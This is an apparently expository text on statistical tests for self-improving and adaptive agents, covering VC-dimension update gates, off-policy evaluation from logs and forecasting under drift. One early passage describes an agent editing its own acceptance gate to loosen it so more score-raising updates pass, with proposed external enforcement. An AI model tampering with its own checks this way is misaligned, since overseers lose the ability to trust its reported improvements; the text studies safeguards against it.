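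The *VC dimension* of a family of rules is the largest number of cases for which the family can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For polynomials of degree 19 it is 20. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) apply this measure to all the rules an agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that learning from a limited number of examples can be guaranteed to work, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this whole collection has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives accurate scores for all the rules at once. If it is infinite, for any sample size there is a larger set of cases on which every pattern of answers is possible, so the sample may give no information about the remaining cases.

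Limiting the flexibility of each version is not enough. An agent that follows one fixed rule at a time has a VC dimension of zero at every moment, but if it can replace that rule with any other, it can reach an unlimited set of rules.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts an update only if it lowers the error on a validation set by at least 2ε + τ and the new version belongs to a collection of rules whose VC dimension is at most K. The operator must fix this collection before seeing the validation data. With high probability, the validation error of every rule in the collection is within ε of its true error. The measured improvement can therefore differ from the true improvement by at most 2ε, so each accepted update lowers the true error by at least τ.

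This rules out bio-creep, because every update must be a real improvement. It also limits the number of updates. If the agent starts with an error of 40%, the best rule in the collection has an error of 25%, and τ is 1 point, the gate can accept at most 15 updates. The gate can use the same validation set for the whole series, because the accuracy guarantee covers every rule in the collection from the start.

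The gate requires large measured gains, however. The size of ε is roughly √[(K + ln(1/α))/n], where n is the number of validation cases and α is the chance that the guarantee fails. If the unspecified constant in this formula is 1, then K = 20, α = 5% and 10,000 cases give an ε of 4.8 points, so an update would need a measured gain of at least 9.6 points. The requirement is much higher for an agent that writes notes. Notes of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, so the VC dimension is only known to be at most about 16,600. With K at that bound and the same 10,000 cases, ε would exceed 100 points, and no update could pass.

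The example also shows that any agent with a size limit is on the safe side of the theorem's boundary, because it has finitely many possible rules. The theorem therefore gives little practical guidance for such agents, whose real problem is having too few tasks for their flexibility. An agent that loses the guarantee also won't necessarily perform worse. Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof shows that self-modification can destroy the guarantee, but not how likely this is. It assumes that the agent is rewarded for flexibility itself and can always become more flexible without fitting the data worse.

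The results also assume that all data come from one unchanging source and that the gate stays fixed. If the agent can edit its gate, it may loosen the conditions because a looser gate accepts more updates that raise the agent's score. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the limit on flexibility. Under the last option, whatever enforces that requirement needs its own check, and so on, a problem they leave unsolved.

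## Can past logs show how another policy would have done?

Most of the tests described so far run a candidate or a frozen copy of the agent on live requests or a benchmark. An operator can sometimes avoid this by using the current agent's logs. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy gathered. It could estimate what a frozen control would have earned on last month's requests without assigning any customers to it, or test an update before release.

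A log contains only the outcome of the action the agent took. If the refund agent offered store credit, the log doesn't show whether a bank transfer would have satisfied the same customer. Any estimate of how another policy would have done has to come from the cases where the agent happened to do what that policy would have done.

### Weighting the records

Let h(a|x) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a on request x, and π(a|x) the probability that the policy under evaluation does. Let q(x, a) be the true success rate of that action on that request. The value of the policy under evaluation is the average over requests of π(a|x) × q(x, a), summed over the actions. Multiplying and dividing by h changes nothing, so

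V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) q(x, a) ] = E[ Σₐ h(a|x) × (π(a|x) / h(a|x)) × q(x, a) ]

The right-hand side is an average over the actions the logging policy takes, so we can estimate it from the log. Each record gets an *importance weight* w = π(a|x)/h(a|x), and the estimate is the average of w × r, where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Statisticians call this method *inverse propensity scoring*.

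Suppose the refund agent has two methods and has logged 1,000 requests. It used method A 90% of the time, with 450 successes in 900 requests, and method B 10% of the time, with 60 successes in 100. The operator wants to know how a policy with the shares reversed would do. Each A record gets weight 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 and each B record gets 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the estimate is

(0.11 × 450 + 9 × 60) / 1,000 = (50 + 540) / 1,000 = 0.59

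The logging policy itself succeeded 51% of the time, so reversing the shares seems to add 8 points. But nine-tenths of the total weight rests on 100 records. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.11² + 100 × 9²) = 1,000,000 / 8,111 ≈ 123

The 1,000 records are about as informative as 123 live requests handled by the reversed policy.

The method needs three things. The log must include the probability of each action at the moment the agent chose it. The logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action that the evaluated policy might take. And the recorded request x must include everything that influenced the agent's choice and also affects the outcome. For example, if employees steered difficult customers to method B and the log didn't record that difficulty, B would look worse than it is.

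Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas note in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) that the weights must average 1, which makes a useful check. Suppose the agent has stopped using an old method that the frozen copy would still use on 10% of requests. The log then has no records of that method on those requests, and the weights average about 0.9. Without this check, the operator would see only the frozen copy's score, with no sign that it was too low.

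### Reducing the noise

Plain inverse propensity scoring is sensitive to how often the logging policy happened to choose each action. If chance had given B 110 requests instead of 100, with both success rates unchanged, the estimate would be 64% instead of 59%. The *self-normalised* estimator avoids most of this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂ = Σ w r / Σ w

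With 110 B records it gives 59.1%. It has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and it needs the same recorded probabilities.

The *doubly robust* estimator adds a model that predicts how likely each action is to succeed on each request. Call its prediction q̂(x, a). The estimate is the average over the log of

Σₐ π(a|x) q̂(x, a) + w × (r − q̂(x, a))

The sum is the model's prediction for the policy under evaluation, and the rest corrects that prediction using the logged outcomes. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 40% for both methods, so the sum is 40%. The corrections add 0.11 × 90 = 10 for the A records and 9 × 20 = 180 for the B records, or 0.19 per request, so the estimate is again 59%. If the model is right, the corrections average zero even with wrong weights, and if the weights are right, the corrections remove the model's errors on average. The estimator is called doubly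 robust because either the model or the weights can be wrong, as long as the other is right.

The table compares typical errors in the example. The fourth row assumes a model that can sort requests into those with a 95% chance of success and those with a 5% chance.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 6.7 points |
| Self-normalised | 4.4 points |
| Doubly robust, predicting each method's average | 4.4 points |
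| Doubly robust, predicting each request's difficulty | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 live requests under the new policy | 1.6 points |

### Standing in for a frozen control

The log is most useful when the two policies usually do the same thing. Suppose the refund agent and its frozen copy would choose the same method on 90% of 10,000 requests. On the other 1,000, the agent uses its new method 90% of the time and the old one 10% of the time. The operator can find these 1,000 by running the frozen copy on the logged requests without carrying out its choices. They give 900 outcomes for the new method and 100 for the old. If about half of the requests succeed, the standard error of the agent's lead in success rate over the frozen copy is about 0.5 percentage points across all 10,000 requests.

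A live control with 10% of the traffic would have a standard error of 1.7 points, and it would give the old method to about 100 customers who would otherwise have received the new one. The live comparison is noisier because it includes thousands of requests that the two versions handle the same way.

This advantage depends on the agent continuing to try the old method. If the agent tried it only 1% of the time, the old method would have about ten outcomes, and the standard error would rise to 1.6 points. The estimate also leaves out anything the frozen copy would do differently later in the conversation.

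### Weights over many steps

An agent that takes many actions before it succeeds or fails has a weight for each one. The weight of the whole episode is their product:

w = π(a₁)/h(a₁) × π(a₂)/h(a₂) × … × π(a_T)/h(a_T)

where each probability depends on everything that happened earlier in the episode. If the average squared weight at one step is c, then n episodes of T steps have an effective sample size of about n/cᵀ. The table shows this for 10,000 logged episodes in which the agent chooses between two actions at each step.

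| Steps | Logged 50/50, evaluated 60/40 | Logged 90/10, evaluated 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,600 | 6,900 |
| 10 | 6,800 | 250 |
| 20 | 4,600 | 6 |
| 100 | 200 | below 1 |

Using only the first five weights for a reward received at step 5 helps a little, as do self-normalised and doubly robust versions for episodes. According to *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2021), long episodes remain a key problem for all of these methods. Newer methods avoid multiplying the weights by estimating how much more often the evaluated policy would visit each situation than the logged policy did. That is easier if situations recur, but a language-model agent's situation is a long text that may never occur twice.

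Language-model agents are an extreme case, because each message is a long series of word choices. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents on four benchmarks, which covered question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The episode weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The paper also tested how well each method ranked several policies, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. Over six comparisons, plain importance weighting averaged −0.61, the doubly robust method −0.15 and the self-normalised method +0.48. On household tasks the self-normalised method scored zero, because a single episode had almost all the weight.

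Liu and colleagues' own method averaged +0.82. It trains a simulator on the logged episodes, runs the new agent in it one step at a time, and predicts the rewards. This is promising, but five of the six comparisons ranked only five policies each, all made by mixing different amounts of random action into one agent. Ranking these is probably easier than ranking two good versions. The 95% interval for the online shopping result was also wide, from +0.11 to +1.00. A ranking also doesn't show whether the better version leads by 1 point or 10. Liu and colleagues suggest using the simulator to choose a few candidates for live tests.

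### What agents' logs usually lack

In the experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the weighting methods the exact probability of every logged action. Operators seldom have these probabilities, because many hosted models don't return them and the checkpoint that produced an old log may no longer exist. A log may also mix several models, prompts and versions.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) does not need the probabilities. It takes a limited number of an older model's answers that people have graded and matches them by meaning to a newer model's ungraded answers. It then uses the human grades to correct an automatic grader, much as the doubly robust estimator corrects a prediction. The quality of the result depends on the similarity measure, which can miss important differences, such as the amount paid in two otherwise similar answers to a refund request.

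An operator who controls the agent's software can take the simpler option of randomising a larger decision. Before each request, the program could choose between two sets of instructions with known probabilities, such as 90% and 10%, and record the choice and its probability. The whole conversation then counts as the outcome of one action and has one weight, however many messages it contains. The operator can use these logs to compare different mixes of the recorded instructions, or rules for choosing between them by type of request, but not to evaluate instructions the agent has never used.

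### When the logging agent was learning

All this assumes that the logging policy stayed the same. An adapting agent changes its policy in response to its results, which biases even a simple average. Suppose an agent tries a method that succeeds half of the time, then uses it on the next request with probability 90% if the first attempt succeeded and 10% if it failed. Across many such agents, the success rate recorded after these two requests averages 40%, not 50%. After a lucky start the agent usually collects another result, which tends to correct the average, but after an unlucky start it usually stops and the low score remains.

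Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that an option's average is biased downward whenever the data collection meets some natural conditions. The bias is usually small in a long log. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, describe a trial that splits its first half evenly between two equally good options, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever is ahead. With 1,000 requests and a 50% success rate, the final average of the option ahead at halfway is about 0.6 percentage points too high on average, and the other's is about 1.5 points too low. Each option is equally likely to be ahead, so over many trials its average is about 0.4 points too low.

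Inverse propensity scoring removes this bias if it uses the probability in force at each step. But in the example with two requests, it estimates a success rate of 500% in the 2.5% of cases where the first attempt fails, the agent tries again, and the second succeeds. In Hadad and colleagues' trial, the second half adds three times as much noise to an option's estimate if the option was behind at halfway as if it was ahead. The estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. An ordinary 95% interval assumes a normal distribution, so it can miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

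More data doesn't solve this. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) studied three common bandit algorithms that update after each batch of users, including *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. When one action is better, the algorithm's choices settle down and the ordinary test works in large samples. When the actions are equally good, the choices never settle, and the test statistic isn't normal however large the batches are. The ordinary test is therefore least reliable, and can give too many false positives, when the new behaviour is no better than the old, which is the case that matters most here.

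### Methods that allow for learning

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to compare the two actions separately within each batch, where the agent's probabilities are constant. Dividing each difference by its standard error gives a score zₜ for batch t, and the combined score for T batches is

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_T) / √T

If the new method leads by 0.6 standard errors in each of twelve weeks, no week is close to significant on its own, but the combined statistic is Z = 12 × 0.6/√12 = 2.08, above the usual threshold of 1.96. Both actions in a batch face the same conditions, so the test also works when success rates rise and fall over time, as long as the gap between the actions stays constant.

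In simulations with batches of 25, this test controlled false positives more reliably than Hadad and colleagues' method when there were fewer than about 300 observations in total. Above 500, Hadad and colleagues' method also kept false positives to its stated rate and was slightly more powerful. The batch test still controlled false positives when the baseline drifted, which the other methods don't guarantee.

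Hadad and colleagues keep the data together and change the weights. Let eₜ be the probability of choosing the action at step t, and Γₜ the doubly robust score at that step. Their estimate of the action's value is

Σ hₜ Γₜ / Σ hₜ

with hₜ proportional to √eₜ in the simplest version. If the predictions are good, the variance of Γₜ is about σ²/eₜ, where σ² is the variance of a single outcome. Multiplying the score by √eₜ multiplies its variance by eₜ, which leaves σ². Every step then contributes the same amount of variance whatever the agent's early luck, and the estimate divided by its standard error becomes approximately normal. For an action chosen with probability 1%, the weight falls from 100 to 10.

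One test used three actions and a modified form of Thompson sampling over 100,000 steps. Ordinary confidence intervals around the average missed the true value far too often when the actions were equally or almost equally good. The unweighted doubly robust estimate was unbiased, but its intervals were very wide. A refined version of the adaptive weights gave intervals with roughly correct coverage, even when the worst action had only about 50 observations.

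*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) uses similar square-root weights in regression models, which can estimate how much a user's circumstances change the benefit of an action. In simulations where the two actions were equally good, the 90% confidence regions from unweighted regressions contained the true values less than 90% of the time, and longer experiments didn't help. The weighted regions had reliable coverage.

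When the agent's choices depend on the request, the noise in each score depends on the mix of requests as well as on one probability. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, therefore estimate the noise at each step from earlier data and divide by it. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021) take a similar approach in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*. In tests by Bibaut and colleagues on 57 public datasets, with 10,000 steps in each simulated log, their method's intervals covered the true value more reliably than those of five other methods. The test was demanding because their exploration schedule gave the agent only about seven random choices per log, apart from some at the start. The ordinary doubly robust estimator came second, and it fell furthest behind when the evaluated policy differed greatly from the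 logging policy or the prediction model was poor.

These methods require the agent to keep exploring, because no weighting can recover the value of an action that the agent uses a few times and then never again. Hadad and colleagues allow the probability of an action to fall over time, but no faster than t^(−α) for some α below 1, so the agent must try poor actions more often than an algorithm designed only to maximise reward would.

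The operator can also choose a learning algorithm whose logs suit ordinary statistical methods. An algorithm is *stable* if the number of times it takes each action is nearly predictable, and ordinary confidence intervals are then valid in large samples. Thompson sampling is not stable when two actions are equally good, and *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) looks for a modification that makes it stable. Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, proved that a stable algorithm can't achieve the best possible rate of regret. The extra loss with their algorithms is modest and grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of steps.

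### Watching a candidate through the log

The intervals so far are valid at one sample size, which the operator chooses beforehand. Karampatziakis and colleagues built confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation, so the operator can check the estimate after every record. They use the betting method. To test whether the evaluated policy has value v, a gambler multiplies their wealth after each record by

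1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − v)

If v is the true value, both brackets average zero, so the game is fair. The interval again contains every v against which the gambler's wealth has stayed below 20.

The first stake, λ₁, is a bet on the weights alone. It cancels some of the noise, even though the average weight is already known to be 1. If λ₁ = −vλ₂, the multiplier simplifies to 1 + λ₂w(r − v), so the outcome matters only through its difference from v. In the refund example, with v = 50% and λ₂ = 0.044, a success with method B multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a failure by 0.8, while the A records hardly change it. If the log continued at the same success rates, the wealth would reach 20 after roughly 1,500 records. Without the bet on the weights, it would take about 3,000, even with the best λ₂.

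Karampatziakis and colleagues assume that the logging policy is fixed and that the largest possible weight is known. Waudby-Smith and colleagues removed both assumptions. Their intervals remain valid even if the logging agent learns and the mix of requests drifts, and the width of the intervals depends on how much the weighted outcomes actually vary. Suppose most patients in a trial receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are then 5 and a few are 1,000, so an interval based on the maximum would be far wider than the data justify.

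Each action must still have a positive probability of being chosen. This excludes logs from UCB algorithms, which choose one action with certainty given the past. An operator with such a log can instead put a confidence sequence around each action's average success rate. Hadad and colleagues found these sequences valid but often wide.

Karampatziakis and colleagues describe *gated deployment*, in which a candidate policy waits in a staging area while the current policy serves all the customers and generates the log. The candidate takes over only when the data reject the hypothesis that the current policy is better. Several candidates can be tested on the same log, but each adds another chance of a false acceptance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues say their method can be extended to limit the share of false discoveries when several policies are tested on the same data.

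### Releasing only above a lower bound

*High-confidence policy improvement* (Thomas and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar rule to a finished log. It computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value and releases the policy only if that bound is above the old policy's value. With a 95% bound, the chance of releasing a worse policy is at most 5%.

The choice of bound can change the decision to release a policy. In the refund example, the reversed policy's estimated gain is 8 points with a standard error of 4.1. A bound based on the normal distribution puts the gain at 1.2 points or more, so the operator would release the policy. Hoeffding's inequality allows for outcomes anywhere between 0 and the largest weight of 9, so its lower bound on the reversed policy's success rate is 0.59 − 9 × √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 24%, far below the old policy's 51%. The log would need about 19,000 records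 before this bound passed 51%.

Bounds that use the observed variance, such as those of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, are usually much tighter. Capping the largest weights can also help. Because rewards are never negative, a cap can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound computed from capped weights is still valid.

For long episodes, bounds of this kind become useless. If every step could have a weight of 9, a ten-step episode could have a weight of about 3.5 billion. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) calls Thomas and colleagues' bounds vacuous over long horizons. The rule would then keep the old policy almost every time, which is safe but prevents the agent from improving.

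The operator also has to choose the candidate without looking at the data used to evaluate it. If an optimiser searches the log for the policy with the highest estimated value, that estimate will be too high on average, because the search favours policies whose estimates are inflated by chance. The usual solution is to choose the candidate on one part of the log and compute the bound on the rest. If the agent has already learned from all its past conversations, none are left for computing the bound, so the operator must set some aside beforehand or wait for new ones. Even then, the bound applies to the conditions under which the log was collected, which may have changed since.

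## How can logged data be used when the world has changed?

Weighting a log correctly shows how well a policy would have performed when the agent gathered the data. An operator choosing a policy for next month needs to know how well it will perform then, and even a very large log can lead to the wrong answer if conditions have changed.

Suppose the refund agent's logs show that, leaving noise aside, a candidate would have completed 60%, 58%, 56%, 54% and 52% of requests in the last five months. The average over the whole log is 56%, but the trend points to 50% next month. More records from the same five months wouldn't remove this 6-point error, because the error comes from the age of the data.

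Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019) show in *When People Change their Mind* that if a policy's value moves by at most k per period, its average over t periods can differ from its current value by up to k(t − 1)/2. With k = 2 points and five months, that is 4 points, the gap between the average of 56% and the latest month's 52%. They propose averaging only the last τ periods, which lowers the limit to k(τ − 1)/2, but the variance rises in proportion to 1/τ. Alternatively, each record's weight can shrink by a constant factor every period. Under steady drift, halving the weight each month gives the same bias and variance as a three-month window. Both methods were more accurate than the plain average in tests on music and bookmark recommendations. But both use only past results, so even the latest month alone gives 52%, which is 2 points too high for next month.

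### Forecasting a policy's value

Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, treated evaluating a policy from logged data as time-series prediction. They estimated the policy's value in each past period, fitted a model to those estimates and extrapolated it to predict the policy's future value. The same period-by-period estimates for a frozen copy of an agent would show how much the world has changed.

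In a simulation, a car gradually lost power and its score fell from about −400 to −650. The forecasts had a typical error of 17.2, compared with 68.2 for the average of all past estimates. On marketing data from a company whose results drifted strongly, the forecasts had an error of 0.0033 orders per visit, compared with 0.0068 for the average. Nobody knew the true values on the real website, so Thomas and colleagues measured these errors against the next noisy estimate, and both include noise that no forecast could remove.

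Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, used the forecast to choose a policy. Their method, Prognosticator, fits a curve by least squares, so the forecast for period k + 1 is

φ(k + 1) (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Y

Y lists the estimated values for the k past periods. φ(i) describes period i, and these descriptions form the rows of Φ. For a straight line, φ(i) is just (i, 1). With five months, the formula reduces to a weighted sum:

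−0.4 × 60 − 0.1 × 58 + 0.2 × 56 + 0.5 × 54 + 0.8 × 52 = 50

The negative weights mean that a low score long ago raises the forecast. Suppose a second policy would have scored 38%, 41%, 44%, 47% and 50%. It would have scored lower than the first in every month, so an average with only positive weights would give it a lower value, but its forecast is 53%.

Extrapolation also amplifies noise. If each monthly estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the forecast has a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the five-month average. The forecast's typical error is smaller only if the value changes by more than about 0.6 points a month.

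Real trends are seldom straight, so Prognosticator combines sine and cosine waves, which can follow many smooth curves. In three simulations, one version of it coped with change better than both a method that learned only from the newest data and a method that weighted all past data equally. The comparison used each method's best settings out of 2,000 combinations, which an operator couldn't identify in advance.

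### How uncertain is the forecast?

The usual formula for a forecast's interval assumes that the errors around the trend are normally distributed and equally large in every period. Importance weights violate both assumptions, because a few records can dominate one month's estimate. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, use the *wild bootstrap* instead:

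1. Fit the trend and record how far each period's estimate lies from it.
2. Toss a coin for each period. Keep the sign of its error on heads and reverse it on tails, then add the errors back to the fitted trend to make an artificial history.
3. Refit the trend to this history, make a new forecast and divide its distance from the original forecast by its standard error.
4. Repeat many times, and use the spread of these ratios to set the width of the interval around the original forecast.

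Each error stays in its own period, so noisy months remain noisy in the artificial histories. Five months allow only 2⁵ = 32 histories, and the intervals have guaranteed coverage only as the number of periods grows. Splitting the log into days or weeks would therefore be better. The guarantee also assumes independent episodes, but when an agent learns from its own results, its episodes depend on one another.

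Their algorithm, SPIN, replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on the candidate's forecast exceeds the upper bound on the current policy's forecast. It chooses and tests the candidate on separate parts of the log. Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a similar test that assumes the world doesn't change, in a simulated recommender system where the user's tastes varied with the seasons. The table shows how often each method chose a policy worse than the existing one, against a target of 5%.

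| Speed of change | SPIN | Test assuming no change | Forecast with no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed no change was most dangerous when change was slow. Fast change made its estimates so variable that it seldom approved anything, while slow change led to wrong conclusions with high confidence. When the world was constant, SPIN's protection against change reduced its gain over the existing policy to 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the simpler test.

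An average can also hide rare bad outcomes. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) forecast the whole distribution of results in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*. For the refund agent, one could estimate the share of requests each month that take more than 20 messages, extend that trend, and repeat this for other thresholds. In a simulated recommender with 1,000 past episodes, bounds that ignored drift failed to contain the true future distribution, while wild bootstrap bounds were more accurate and widened as the drift got faster.

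### Using old records to reduce noise

An operator who needs only the current value doesn't have to extrapolate, but may have few recent records. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) adapts a solution from survey sampling. The method trains the doubly robust estimator's prediction model, r̂, only on old periods and corrects its predictions with the latest period's log. Because r̂ is already fixed when the new records arrive, an outdated prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

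Liu and colleagues reduce the noise further by replacing r̂ with β₁ + β₂r̂ and fitting the two coefficients to the recent records. If every kind of request has become 10 points harder, the fit gives β₁ = −0.1 and β₂ = 1. This corrects the old model's predictions without retraining it. Setting both coefficients to zero gives inverse propensity scoring, and setting β₂ to zero while fitting β₁ gives the self-normalised estimator. Fitting the coefficients to the same records introduces a small bias, which roughly halves when the number of records doubles.

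Suppose half of all refund requests are easy and half are hard. Last month both refund methods succeeded on 90% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones, and this month they succeed on 80% and 20%. The agent logs 1,000 requests a month and chooses method A 90% of the time. The operator wants to estimate the current success rate of a policy that chooses A 10% of the time. The true rate is 50%. The table assumes that the old log was enough to learn last month's rates accurately.

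| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| This month only, self-normalised | 50% | 4.5 points |
| Both months pooled, self-normalised | 55% | 3.2 points |
| Old model corrected with this month's log | 50% | 3.8 points |
| Old model refitted and corrected | 50% | 3.7 points |

Pooling looks the most precise, but its 95% interval would contain the true value only about 65% of the time. The refitted model is as precise as the self-normalised estimator would be with about 460 additional recent records.

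Liu and colleagues tested their estimator on film ratings from about 2,000 active users, divided into 24 periods of 60 days, and on a classification dataset with artificial reward changes. It was more accurate than inverse propensity scoring and the self-normalised estimator. A model trained on just one earlier period reduced the error substantially. The estimator's intervals were the narrowest of those with the desired coverage. Pooling even one earlier period of film ratings made the intervals invalid.

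The method assumes that rewards stay constant within each period and that the operator knows where the periods begin. It doesn't require smooth change between periods, so it can still work after a sudden break once some new data are available.

### When the agent changes the world

A trend in logged data is specific to the policies that produced the data. Another policy would have faced the same changes in the world if those changes happened independently of the agent, but it might have faced different ones if the agent's actions caused them. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues call the first case passive, the second active, and a mixture of the two hybrid in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023).

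Their example is a robot that earns a reward of 8 for doing a day's task by walking and 10 for doing it by running. Running wears out its motors, which reduces the reward for both on later days. If each day of running cuts all later rewards by 1%, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day from the 24th day. Over 100 days it earns about 634, compared with 800 for a robot that always walks. But on any given day running earns a higher reward than walking, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes keeps choosing to run.

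A log from a robot that mostly walks would show only slow wear, so extending that trend would overestimate how well a policy that runs would perform. The same could happen if a generous refund agent attracted dishonest claims that its cautious predecessor never received.

Chandak and colleagues assume *higher-order stationarity*, which means that conditions may change but the rule by which they change stays fixed. A policy's value in the next period depends only on its value now and on which policy is running now. Their method, OPEN, estimates that rule and applies it forward:

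1. It uses importance weights to estimate the evaluated policy's value in each past period.
2. It weights each step from one period to the next a second time, by how likely the evaluated policy was to have taken the actions that led to the change.
3. It regresses each period's value on the one before, using the doubly weighted data.
4. It starts from the latest estimate and applies the fitted rule repeatedly to forecast the future.

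The second weighting leaves little usable data. If the logged robot ran on 10% of days, it ran on both days in only about 1% of pairs of consecutive days, and each of those pairs has a weight of 10 × 10 = 100. A log of 1,000 days contains about ten such pairs.

Noise causes another problem in the third step. If chance accounts for half of the variation in the estimates, an ordinary regression estimates the link between one period and the next at only about half its true strength, however long the log. OPEN first predicts each period's value from the previous estimate, then uses the prediction in place of the noisy estimate. This works because the previous estimate is related to the current value but uncorrelated with the error in the current estimate.

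Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations: the robot, a car that wears out, diabetes treatment, and an air ambulance service that faces fluctuating demand and slows with use. OPEN generally predicted future performance better than Prognosticator and two methods that don't model change, even in the diabetes simulation, where all the change was passive. Its estimates could still be very noisy when change was fast.

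Predicting next month's success rate from a single past value may be too simple for a refund agent. A success rate of 55% could result from a temporary website fault or a lasting rise in dishonest claims, which would lead to different results next month. Using several past values, as Chandak and colleagues do in their experiments, may help to tell such cases apart.

### Patterns that return

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, forecast from past times that resemble the target time. The operator chooses a *time feature* φ(t), such as the day of the week or the season. To estimate a policy's value at a future time t′, their estimator, OPFV, averages over the log

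[1 if φ(t) = φ(t′), otherwise 0] / p(φ(t′)) × w × (r − f̂(x, t, a)) + Σₐ π(a|x) f̂(x, t′, a)

where p(φ(t′)) is the share of the log that has the target's time feature, and f̂ is a model that predicts rewards from the request, time and action. To forecast a December from a year of logs spread evenly over the months, the first term gives December records a weight of 12 and all others zero. It can therefore capture a holiday slump that a line through recent months would miss, but it uses only a twelfth of the records. A finer time feature reduces bias and increases noise, and OPFV chooses between candidate features by estimating both.

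The log must contain at least one earlier time with the same feature. f̂ must predict any changes between two Decembers, and OPFV is unbiased if these predictions are correct on average. Shimizu and colleagues used a random forest for f̂ in their simulations. A random forest can't extend a trend beyond the dates it has seen, so in the five-month example it would predict about 52% for next month, not 50%.

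In the simulations, OPFV used data from one year with eight seasons to forecast the next year, which had the same seasons. It tracked the changes in value more closely than Prognosticator, which failed badly in some seasons. When the seasons explained 20% or less of the reward, all the methods performed about equally.

The researchers also used OPFV to learn recommendation policies from a month of logs from the video app Kuaishou, then estimated the policies' value over the following month. The reward was viewing time divided by video length.

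| Method | Average value over 10 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Doubly robust | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Reward model alone | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| OPFV, day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| OPFV, feature chosen from the data | 1.67 | 0.63 |

The best version of OPFV leads Prognosticator by 0.28 and the simple reward model by 0.19. If the runs were independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.27 and 0.22, so chance could explain either lead. The values are also off-policy estimates from the second month's data, because nobody deployed the policies.

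### When the trend breaks

Prognosticator and SPIN assume that a policy's value changes smoothly, and OPFV gains its advantage from recurring patterns. A website redesign may cause a change that is neither smooth nor recurring. Suppose the candidate's value drops to 40% in the sixth month and stays there. The table compares three forecasts, each using all the data available before the forecast month.

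| Month | True value | Straight-line trend | Average of all months | Latest month only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 7 | 40% | 41% | 53% | 40% |
| 8 | 40% | 37% | 51% | 40% |
| 9 | 40% | 35% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 49% | 40% |

The trend misses the drop in month 6 by 10 points. Its forecast for month 7 is almost right, but only because the line has become steeper. It then forecasts further falls that don't happen, and by month 10 it is 6 points too low. An operator relying on this forecast might abandon a policy that has been stable for four months.

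Chandak and colleagues suggest testing whether the assumed trend fits the data before relying on SPIN. The test could reveal the problem from month 7 onward, but not before the break, because the first five values lie exactly on a line. The wild bootstrap would also give a very narrow interval around 50%, because those values leave it almost no errors to resample.

The bounds in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* can be adjusted for a break if the operator can limit its size in advance. If no outcome's probability can shift by more than ε, widening the bounds by ε keeps them valid. Here ε would have to be at least 10 percentage points, which would make most comparisons between policies inconclusive.

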